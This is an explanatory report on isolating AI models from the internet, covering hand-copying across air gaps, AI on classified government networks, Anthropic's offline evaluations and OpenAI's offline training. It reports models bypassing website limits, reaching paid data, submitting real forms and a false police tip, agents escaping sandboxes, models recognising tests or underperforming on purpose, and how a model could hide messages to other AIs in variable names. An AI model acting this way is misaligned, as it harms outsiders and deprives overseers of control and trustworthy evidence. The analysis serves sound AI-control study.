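Typing doesn't remove information hidden in the visible text. An AI could encode a message in its choices between equally sensible variable names, and the typist would have to copy whichever names it chose. One such choice every ten lines would carry about five pages of hidden text in a program the size of Bun. That is much less than the spaces could carry, but it could still be enough for instructions to another AI system. People could remove most of the hidden text by rewriting the program in their own words, though this would take far longer and introduce new mistakes.

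If a report contains bad advice or a persuasive lie, an exact typed copy does too, and the typist has had to read the original closely.

### Why understanding takes longer than copying

Suppose a login program should lock an account after five wrong passwords, but the AI wrote it to reset the count to zero whenever the page reloads. Every line would look normal to a typist who can't program, and even a programmer might miss the problem because the line that resets the count could be hundreds of lines from the line that checks it.

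The protection therefore comes mainly from people who understand the output, and they are slower than typists. If a reviewer can check 200 lines of code an hour, reviewing Bun would take about 3,900 hours, more than twice as long as typing it. An expert might need weeks to decide whether a single page on a dangerous subject, such as the design of a virus, was safe to release.

Reviewers also miss flaws. Garza and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which inspectors had error rates between 16.4% and 30.0%. If code reviewers missed flaws at those rates and a program contained ten, one reviewer would have a 3% to 17% chance of finding all ten. Two reviewers working independently would have a 39% to 76% chance. These chances are probably too high for AI safety, because two reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult flaws, and an AI hiding a flaw would make it hard to spot.

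Copying errors also make investigations harder. A dangerous line in the typed program could have come from the AI or from a typist's mistake. The site needs to keep the original output on the isolated network so that investigators can compare it with the typed copy.

Hand copying might still help reviewers, because slow typing gives an organization a reason to ask for less output, and short programs are easier to understand. But the organization could get the same benefit by limiting how many lines the AI may submit and sending them over a cable after review.

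### Fatigue, shortcuts and the pressure to automate

The typing and data-entry experiments don't show how accurate people remain over a full working day. Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers typed only briefly, and the undergraduates entered data in 90-minute sessions. Someone who copied code for seven hours a day would probably make more mistakes toward the end of a shift, but might make fewer after months of practice, so their overall error rate could be higher or lower than in the experiments.

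Students who checked their entries by eye found the work more frustrating than those who typed everything twice, even after the researchers allowed for the time each method took. Having staff compare two screens all day would therefore be both ineffective and unpleasant. Reviewers may also stop reading carefully, as users do with permission prompts, because almost everything they check will be harmless.

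Tired or busy people also look for shortcuts. The second typist in a double-entry system might copy the first one's file instead of typing from the screen, so the two versions would match and appear free of errors. Someone might photograph the isolated screen with a phone and let software extract the text. People could do these things without bad intentions, and the organization might not notice for months because the only visible effect would be faster work.

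Managers have the same incentive to save time, and they can act on it openly. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, call double entry the gold standard for medical questionnaires, but they tested automatic scanning as an alternative because double entry is laborious. The PGP volunteers replaced most of their proofreading with better scanning within months, and the software company that He and colleagues studied turned to AI reviewers. These were reasonable ways to save labor, but at an air gap the slow human step provides the protection.

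An organization can forbid phones near the isolated machines. It can also have the connected computer record every keystroke, since a typist who enters 3,500 characters in one second has obviously pasted them. Checking whether reviewers are paying attention is harder. One method is to plant known flaws in the output and count how many the reviewers report. If they find only 14 out of 20, the organization should slow down or hire more people. Even a perfect score would show only that reviewers can find the kinds of flaw their colleagues thought to plant.

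## AI models on classified government networks

US government agencies already run commercial AI models on networks with no internet connection. The people who need the output work on the same networks, so nobody has to copy it by hand. But the agencies isolated these models to protect secret data, so the systems are better evidence of how useful an isolated model can be than of how well isolation controls it.

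### Microsoft's isolated GPT-4

In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network that only the US government could reach. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported a Microsoft executive's claim that this was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. Microsoft had spent 18 months on the project, including overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model answered questions and wrote code, and was meant for analyzing top-secret information. About 10,000 people could in theory use it.

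GPT-4 could read users' files, but Microsoft kept the model static, so nothing in those files changed its weights. William Chappell, the Microsoft technology chief in charge of the project, did not want the model to learn from people's questions and later reveal what they contained. An air gap alone would not prevent that, because the information would pass between two people on the same network. For example, if the model were trained on an analyst's questions about a secret informant, a colleague with no right to know the informant's name might learn it from an answer.

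The intelligence agencies still had to test and approve the system. In January 2025, DefenseScoop reported that Microsoft had received authorization for 26 more products in its top-secret cloud, including the service that provides OpenAI's models. Agencies could then use the newer GPT-4o for their most classified work.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, put OpenAI's models on its supercomputer, Venado. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado moved to a classified network early that year and was running OpenAI's o3 model by August. Researchers at Los Alamos share Venado with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Their work on it includes studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. The announcement does not list the files or programs that o3 can use, so it is unclear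 whether the model only answers questions or also works as an agent.

The move took a large computer away from open science. In its first year, Venado supported research on new materials, disease treatment and the power grid. It is now used for national security. The laboratory had always intended to move it, and planned another machine for basic research in 2026. An organization that needs AI for both secret and open work may have to pay for two sets of hardware.

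### The military's networks in 2026

The Pentagon uses AI at several levels of secrecy. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* cited a Reuters report that Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot from a leading company available on classified networks, where the military plans missions and selects targets. This seems to conflict with the existence of Microsoft's classified service, unless Reuters meant only the military's own systems.

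Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In May, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight other companies to put AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection. The stated tasks were combining data, improving situational awareness and supporting decisions.

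By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. That included all the work on Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining military data, which more than 100,000 people use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Michael had publicly defended the break with Anthropic, so his comparison is not neutral. The switch still suggests that an organization can replace the model on an isolated network and keep the software around it.

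Far more people use AI on the Pentagon's unclassified network. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used its GenAI.mil platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. A senior official said the Pentagon would also deploy the latest models across its secret network (SIPRNet), its top-secret network (JWICS), and special access programs, which have even tighter rules about who may see their information.

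### New models arrive late

A new model reaches an isolated network only after someone brings it in, installs it and gets approval to run it. This delay has shortened considerably since 2024.

| Model | Public release | On a classified network | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, before approval | 14 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | By August 2025 | Up to 4 months |
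| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | January 2026 | 5 weeks |

Microsoft announced GPT-5.2 for commercial customers on December 11 (Microsoft, 2025) and published *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) 35 days later, on January 15. The Pentagon wants the latest models slightly faster, within 30 days of their public release, according to a January memo described in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

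But one quick delivery does not keep a network up to date. *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), a guide to Microsoft's government cloud last updated in August 2026, still listed GPT-5.2 as the recent addition to the classified versions. That month, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available for unclassified government work, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). Some classified systems may have received newer models by another route, as Michael's remark about Maven suggests. But an agency that relied on the models in Microsoft's list would have had one almost eight months old.

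Staff on a classified network may therefore have both an older model and fewer tools, each of which lowered Claude's scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

New information arrives late for the same reason. A model can have access to thousands of secret reports on a foreign port but not to the news that the port closed this morning, unless somebody has brought that news in. A one-way link can deliver news automatically, but the agency has to decide in advance what to collect, so an analyst who suddenly needs a shipping company's accounts may still have to look them up on another computer.

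### Services that agencies have to rebuild

A company that uses AI through a public cloud gets many other services from the same provider. On an isolated network, someone has to install and maintain them separately. *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models* (Galpin-Swan, 2026) lists software that coordinates a model's tasks, monitors its performance, identifies users, enforces rules and keeps records for auditors. Galpin-Swan argues that a model without these services often works but disappoints people who are used to modern AI. He works for DXC Technology, which sells this kind of engineering, and he gives no figures. Still, Microsoft's 26 additional authorizations show that an agency needs much more than the model. Sanfilippo notes that some commercial services are missing from Microsoft's government cloud and that nobody can reliably predict when they will arrive.

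A model on a classified network can't use an internet search engine that somebody else maintains, so the agency has to index its own documents and update the index as staff write new ones. The search software must also check what each user may read, because two people with top-secret clearance may have access to different classified programs. Without that check, the AI would reveal secrets to people who aren't allowed to see them, even if nothing left the network.

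Programming tools require similar work. The agency has to bring in copies of the free libraries that programs need, check them, and replace them when developers fix bugs. A coding agent that needs a missing library may have to wait days for a person to approve the library.

An official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes using Claude at home, which gives a rough idea of how much missing services can matter. The official complained that other software could not connect to GenAI.mil, that it could not work inside an email inbox, and that it did not let the official build agents.

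This is one person's estimate, and it concerns the unclassified network, so it does not measure the effect of an air gap. Other staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April, according to an official Harper cites, so access to its features may vary. But all three complaints are about links between the AI and other software, and the government could provide those links inside its own network, so much of the lost usefulness might be recoverable without connecting the model to the internet.

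Computing power is harder to replace. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Harper's conference audience that the department did not have enough capacity. The shortage affects the whole industry, but a public cloud can shift spare machines from one customer to another. An isolated network has only the machines inside it, so the agency must buy enough for its busiest hours or make users wait.

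### Why the models remain useful

These losses are smaller than they would be for an ordinary business, because the agencies' most valuable data are already on the isolated networks. An intelligence analyst who wants a summary of 300 intercepted messages needs only the messages and a model that can read them. The people who will read the summary are on the same network, so it doesn't have to cross the air gap.

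The air gap does not slow conversation, because the model and its users share a network and each reply appears on the user's screen. If replies had to be copied by hand, serving 10,000 people who each received 20 replies of 2,000 characters a day would take about 3,700 typists working seven-hour days.

Unlike most customers, the agencies in practice had to choose between an isolated model and no model for their top-secret reports, because they could not lawfully paste them into the public version of ChatGPT. Even an outdated model with poor search tools could be an improvement over none. By contrast, a company that isolates a model because it fears what the model might do usually starts with one that could use the internet, and loses whatever benefit the connection provided.

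The size of the improvement is uncertain because public measures of productivity or cost on classified networks are hard to find. Manson's report and the Los Alamos announcement include neither. The closest figures come from MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, in which an Army captain says that one agent cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15 and another cut a reporting task from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. But his team built the agents, he did not describe how the time was measured, and the tasks were not specific to classified networks. A useful study would give similar staff the same unclassified task on classified and unclassified networks and compare the time, the errors and the cost of running each system.

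### Keeping secrets in and keeping a model under control

Classified networks isolate AI models mainly to protect secret data. The isolation also makes the models' weights harder to steal, but nobody designed these networks to stop a model from acting harmfully. Protecting data and preventing harmful actions lead to different decisions about what a model may do inside the network.

| Decision | To protect secrets | To restrain the model |
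|---|---|---|
| Files it may read | Everything its user may read | Only what the task requires |
| Systems it may change | Any that would save staff time | As few as possible |
| Who receives its output | Any authorized person | People who check it before acting |
| Requests it refuses | As few as possible | Any that could cause serious harm |

The Pentagon's requests fit the first aim. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". An officer planning an operation has good reason to want this, since a model that refuses every question about explosives would be of little use. But fewer refusals mean that the model will carry out more mistaken or unlawful requests, which the air gap does not catch.

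Restraint has to come from other measures. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon allows any lawful use, but The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* describes several conditions: OpenAI is allowed to build technical safeguards into its models, its engineers work alongside government staff on classified projects, and the models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as autonomous weapons. Having engineers on site may matter a great deal, because developers normally monitor their own servers for misuse and can't do so on a network they can't reach.

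### What could go wrong inside the boundary

An air gap stops an agent on a classified network from emailing a secret file to a stranger, but an agent with permission to edit the military's records could still delete a supply database or move a hospital to the wrong place on a targeting map. A chatbot's mistake would do no damage until someone acted on it, but an agent with broad editing rights could change hundreds of records before anyone noticed.

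An outage with no known link to AI shows how disruptive a problem inside an isolated network can be. In November 2026, the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) went down intermittently. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the agency closed its headquarters to most employees one evening and staggered their return the next day. The Director of National Intelligence blamed maintenance affecting PHP, a common programming language. A source said that the agency's classified national security work continued, so the harm seems to have been limited. But the network depended on the same kind of software as computers outside it, and an AI agent with permission to maintain that software could make a similar mistake.

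The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that a contractor for Accenture gave a Claude coding agent administrator rights on a system used by several intelligence agencies. The agent reportedly ran on the Pentagon's unclassified network for two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations meritless, and there is no indication that anyone reached a classified system. If the report is right, a working air gap would have stopped the agent from sending out the passwords, but the agent could still have used its rights to change the system's code.

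Code can also move from unclassified networks into classified ones. WIRED noted that the military often tests tools on the unclassified network before moving them to secret ones, and a former NSA hacker told the magazine that a program could behave normally during testing and maliciously after the move. Keeping the agent outside the air gap would not help if staff brought its code inside without finding the flaw.

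A model that is good at finding security flaws poses a greater danger. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, who said in June, citing the head of the NSA, that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official told the Associated Press, more cautiously, that Mythos had identified weaknesses during a test, which does not mean that anyone exploited them. It is also unclear whether Mythos started inside the networks. Even by the official's account, classified systems contain flaws that an advanced model can find. The scientists who want developers to air-gap cyber-capable models would therefore have to consider what else is on the isolated network.

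Secrets can also spread among people inside a classified network. A Broadcom executive quoted by MeriTalk imagined an AI that reads maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment reports and deployment plans, then predicts which military units will have problems over the next 60 days. That prediction appears in no single document and may be more sensitive than any of them. Software that checks only whether a user may read each source could show the prediction to someone who should not see it.

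Agencies can reduce these risks by requiring a person to approve the changes a model proposes, keeping backups that the model can't alter, and giving each agent access to only a few systems. Each measure slows the work somewhat. An agent that only drafts a change to a supply database saves less time than one that makes the change itself, even though both run behind the same air gap.

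## Anthropic's tests without the live internet

In October 2026, Anthropic disconnected its models from the live internet during internal evaluations, the tests it runs to learn what a model can do and how it behaves. It did so after finding that its models had done things on other people's websites that they should not have, whereas government agencies isolate AI models mainly to protect secrets. The products that customers use are not covered, so Anthropic has to rely on offline tests to judge how a model will behave when it is connected.

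### What the review found

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behavior. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and kept most of the organizations' names private, partly at their request.

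Most of these cases involved what the company calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. For example, when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in the site to finish its calculations. A person would probably have emailed the university. Many cases began with an unclear or impossible task, and a model trained to complete tasks may treat a broken website as another problem to solve.

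Other cases resulted as much from the design of the test as from the model. In one, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Without a live internet connection, the same mistakes would not have affected anyone.

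### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. On July 18, it was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about a homicide. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

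The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

Anthropic said that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also said that their safeguards had limited the harm, but that it was no less serious for an AI system to present invented information as a witness's.

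Both judgments can be true because the first is about what happened and the second about what could have happened. A spam filter stopped the tip, but Anthropic did not control the filter and could not have relied on it. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent days looking for a person who did not exist, and for at least 72 days nobody could have told them that a machine had written it.

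### What Anthropic cut off

Before October, Anthropic had cut off live internet access only for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. It set those limits after the more serious incidents of the summer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company was deliberately running models without their cybersecurity safeguards when a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment gave the models internet access. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute intentionally connected Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet, where it took unauthorized actions.

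In October, Anthropic decided to extend the cut-off to all internal evaluations. It dropped some public tests, moved others offline and restricted what Claude can do with its internet tools. It also added software that detects and blocks the kinds of behavior it had found. This software runs during most evaluations and most staff use of Claude as an agent.

The cut-off would not have prevented every case. Mythos 5 reached paid data twice, once during an evaluation and once during internal use, while working for a company researcher. For internal use, Anthropic now relies on detection and blocking. A rule against live access also doesn't prevent configuration mistakes like the one behind the July incidents, because the people running those tests did not know the models were connected to the internet.

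Search Engine Journal notes that the report announced no change to web access in customer products. Customers send Claude to far more websites than Anthropic's testers do, but the testers work with unreleased models whose behavior isn't yet known, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and often give a model a task it can't complete to see what it does. Customers usually get models that have already been through this testing. Cutting off customers would also lose much more usefulness, because many of them pay for Claude to search the web and use websites.

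### Why some tests need live websites

An algebra test works equally well offline, but a test of whether a model can find things on the web needs a web to search. Developers run public web-search tests on the live internet by default and use the scores to compare their models with other companies'. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% on BrowseComp with a live connection.

A search test can run offline on a stored copy of the web. A test that involves doing something on a website needs more than saved pages, because most of the processing happens on the site's own servers. For example, a saved copy of an airline's booking page shows the form, but nothing happens when the agent presses "search", so the developer has to build an imitation of the airline's system, with invented flights, prices and error messages.

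| What the developer does | What the test can still measure | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a set of pages | Finding and combining information | Recent information, and sites that respond to the user |
| Builds an imitation website | Filling in forms, clicking and recovering from errors | Faults and oddities that the builders did not think of |
| Restricts the tools on the live web | Reading current pages | Tasks that need the blocked actions |
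| Drops the test | Nothing | Any comparison with older or rival models |

A saved set of pages can make a search test either harder or easier. If the set contains the necessary pages for 95% of the questions, even a perfect searcher could answer only those, plus any others it remembered from training. But finding one page among 100,000 is much easier than among billions, so a mediocre searcher might do better offline than online. So if a new model scored 92% on the saved pages, nobody could tell whether it was better than Opus 5.

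Anthropic could partly solve this problem by running Opus 5 on the saved pages too. That would show which of its own models was better at searching them, but Anthropic still could not compare them with another company's model that had used the live web. The saved pages may also favor older models. Test builders tend to save the pages that existing models visited, so a new model with a better way of searching might look for pages that nobody had saved.

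### Why live scores can also mislead

Testing on the live web has flaws too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to public tests leak onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of software, so a model can come across them in its search results. Anthropic also found cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

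A developer that saves its own set of web pages can leave out the ones containing answers, and everyone who uses the set searches the same material. On the live web, a page may disappear between one company's test and another's, so a score that is two points lower may reflect a worse model or a change in the web.

A good stored collection may therefore be better in some ways than the live internet for measuring how well a model searches. The developer can repeat the test, but can't measure how the model handles current events and unfamiliar sites. The case for live testing is stronger when the developer wants to know whether the model will behave safely.

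### Why behavior is harder to test offline

An imitation website has only the weaknesses its builders gave it. The websites in Anthropic's report were ordinary public ones, including a tip form that did not require a name and data services that were easy to use without paying. A test designer might have thought of some of these, but is less likely to have built an imitation police website to find out whether Claude would invent a witness while making up sample tasks. If Anthropic had always tested offline, it might have learned about some of these behaviors only when a customer or website owner complained.

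Finding rare behavior also takes a lot of testing. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of showing it, and a developer would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. Customers may give a popular model that many tasks in a very short time. Writing that many varied tasks on convincing imitation websites is a large job, whereas the live web already has that variety.

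A model may also notice that a website is fake from clues such as prices that never change or a shop with only six products. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic said its models sometimes recognized a test and changed their behavior, and might do so more often than researchers could detect. A model could also perform badly on purpose, for instance to hide a dangerous ability or reduce monitoring.

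OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. These models often engage in what OpenAI calls metagaming, which roughly means thinking about the test instead of the task. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that takes a warning sign for part of a puzzle might ignore it to solve the puzzle.

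A developer therefore can't correct for an artificial test by assuming that real behavior will be somewhat worse, because it could also be better. In the same study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. An offline test might therefore still show which of two models is safer, even if it gives the wrong rate of misbehavior for both. But the study compared tests with real use in general, not offline websites with live ones, so the ranking might be less reliable for agents that use the web.

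OpenAI says that a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, because newer models are better at spotting inconsistencies in made-up data. A developer that tests offline therefore has to keep improving its imitation websites to get equally good evidence. Testing on real websites avoids this work, although a model may still guess from a strange task that it is being tested.

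Tests can be realistic in some ways without an internet connection. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a paper published on November 13 that tests with a single question may not reveal how a model behaves in practice. A model might refuse a harmful request at first and then give in after the user rephrases it several times. Anthropic can test this offline with people or other models playing the user, but simulating the whole web is harder.

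### When to reconnect

Anthropic said the cut-off would last until it had confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch behavior like the cases it reported. It tested its new blocking software on those cases, and the software stopped all of them.

That result is necessary, but it doesn't show that the software is reliable. Even if it had blocked 20 out of 20 cases picked at random from everything that could go wrong, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, because software that misses 14% of cases has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 random cases without a miss. The reported cases were also ones Anthropic already knew about, not a random sample, and the next problem may look quite different.

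Offline evaluations no longer produce the examples of misbehavior on real websites that Anthropic needs to test its monitoring. The company can still use old transcripts and its staff's everyday work with Claude, and it can write simulated incidents. OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents in October, according to Kumari. A developer could also reconnect in stages, starting with websites that it owns or whose owners have agreed to take part. Evaluations would then include some real servers and real errors without involving strangers, but probably not the neglected websites where several of the problems occurred.

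After the summer's incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes per transcript, that review would have taken one person about 380 working years. But the reviewing model came from the same family as the models it was checking, so it may have similar blind spots. Anthropic reported the search on September 9 and discovered the police tip 19 days later, so the search either did not include that transcript, was not looking for false tips, or missed this one.

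Anthropic's experience also suggests that outside checks are useful. Its first review missed a group of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. The company noticed them in August only because it was preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January.

An outside reviewer would also have difficulty confirming that the tests were cut off from the internet. A list of tests that Anthropic believes are offline would not be enough, because the company had been wrong about that before. The reviewer would need records of network traffic from the test computers, including computers that other companies run for Anthropic.

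Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it is fixing or removing training environments that reward Claude for getting around restrictions. It is also extending its alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, from coding to web search and computer use. These changes could address the cause of many of the cases. But Anthropic would still have to check whether the training worked on real websites, and with its evaluations offline, much of the evidence would have to come from staff and customers using Claude on the live web.

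## OpenAI's training on a stored copy of the web

Two weeks after Anthropic took its internal tests offline, OpenAI announced that it would keep its most advanced models off the live internet during training. Training is harder to disconnect than most testing because a model that will use the web for customers has to practice using it. OpenAI now has its models practice on a large stored copy of the web.

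### Why models in training used the internet

Training a language model has two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that the developer has already saved, so it needs no internet connection. The second stage includes reinforcement learning, in which an agent may need websites, programs and files to work with. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes OpenAI staff on how they trained ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and operates a computer. They gave the model its tools, let it work out when to use each one, and scored the result. OpenAI could run this training on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once.

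With so many attempts, even rare behavior is likely to occur. If a model tries something harmful once in a million attempts, a run of ten million attempts will contain about ten cases. Reinforcement learning can also make the behavior more common. Suppose a model gets stuck on a question, breaks into a server that holds the answer, and earns full marks. Unless the scoring software detects the break-in, training will make the model more likely to break in again.

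Before July 2026, OpenAI ran some of its training and testing tasks in sandboxes and disabled internet access for some of them. A model that needed extra software could get it through a package manager (a service that supplies ready-made programs) that OpenAI hosted on its own network.

### From the July breach to the October announcement

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

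OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code. Staff then examined each workload, such as a training run or a test, to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI described these steps on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

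In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned run remained on hold. The breach was only one reason for the delay. OpenAI had also concluded on August 7 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of dangerous cybersecurity ability.

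By September, OpenAI's frontier models were training in what the company calls an offline world. On September 20, one of them got past its confinement and reached a public chatbot. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and that a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The model kept working for almost two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was a false alarm.

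OpenAI abandoned the training of that model and paused training its most capable models for eleven days. It resumed training on October 1 and explained its new approach on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

OpenAI was already using the offline world when the September lapse occurred, although some news reports describe it as the company's response. OpenAI's statement on X, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, makes clear that the model had escaped from the offline world. The October post therefore announced stronger barriers around the existing setup and committed OpenAI to keeping it for all frontier training.

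### What the offline world contains

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* lists an internal search index, copies of web pages and a message board as parts of OpenAI's offline training environment. Agents there can search, browse, use applications and work with other agents without connecting to anyone else's computers.

Suppose an agent's training task is to find out when a small museum bought a particular painting. The agent types a query, and the internal index returns a list of saved pages. The agent opens a few of them, finds the museum's annual report and gives a year. The training software compares the answer with the correct year and adjusts the model. The agent has practiced choosing search terms and deciding which source to trust and when to stop, skills it would also need on the live web.

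Saved pages make both training and testing repeatable. This matters in training because a developer often has a model try the same task many times and reinforces whatever the successful attempts had in common.

Live training on this scale would also burden other people's websites. If 200,000 virtual machines each opened a page every ten seconds, they would send 20,000 requests a second. Large sites could handle their share of that, but a small museum's site might not, and many sites would block the machines.

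| What the model practices | What the offline world provides | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | An index of saved pages | Pages published since the last update |
| Reading and comparing sources | Copies of web pages | Sites that change, fail or block automated visitors |
| Using applications | Applications cut off from the live internet | Real accounts, with real money and data |
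| Working with others | A message board for agents | Replies from strangers |

OpenAI has also sold customers a version of this arrangement called offline web search, an option for some ChatGPT workspaces that searches pages OpenAI has saved. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Has A Web Cache* quotes a help page that describes some of its weaknesses. ChatGPT can't retrieve a page that isn't in the collection. Pages are updated on different schedules, and ChatGPT can't always tell a user how old a copy is. The collection OpenAI uses for training may differ, but any collection of saved pages has these problems to some degree.

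The help page also warns that saved pages may contain malicious instructions, so a stored copy doesn't prevent prompt injection. But if an agent in training follows a hidden instruction to send a password to a stranger, the stranger never receives it, and OpenAI can train the model to ignore such instructions.

### Practicing without real consequences

A developer can build some consequences into simulated applications. An imitation shop can record each purchase, so that the scoring software can check whether the agent bought one printer or two and deduct points if the agent spent money without permission. But the simulation has only the consequences that somebody thought to include. A real duplicate order might use up the last printer in stock, or overdraw a customer's account and trigger a bank charge.

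A model that has broken thousands of imitation websites without penalty might treat a real one the same way. OpenAI's research on alignment tests found that some models ignored warnings more often when they treated the situation as a test or a puzzle. Penalizing damage to imitation sites as if they were real could prevent this, but the developer would have to notice the damage first.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". The word "most" leaves room for tests where a stored copy isn't enough. In a cybersecurity test that began on July 25, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. This access also made it possible for the agents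 to affect outsiders. OpenAI reports that the institute found 19 cases in which agents went beyond the limits of the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How well the skills carry over to the live web

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison between training on a stored copy of the web and training on the open internet, and UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, citing TechCrunch, reports that nobody knows how the two compare. Research on much smaller models gives some idea of how much a model loses by learning on a copy.

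Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, trained language models to answer questions using a search engine, but during training a second language model made up the search results. Only some of the invented documents were useful, and their quality fell as training went on, so the model being trained had to learn to cope with poor results. This worked about as well as training with a real search engine when the second model had 7 billion weights, and slightly better when it had 14 billion.

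*ZeroSearch* suggests that a model can learn when to search and how to use the results from invented pages, without access to the real web. Saved pages are more realistic than invented ones, so this is encouraging for OpenAI's approach.

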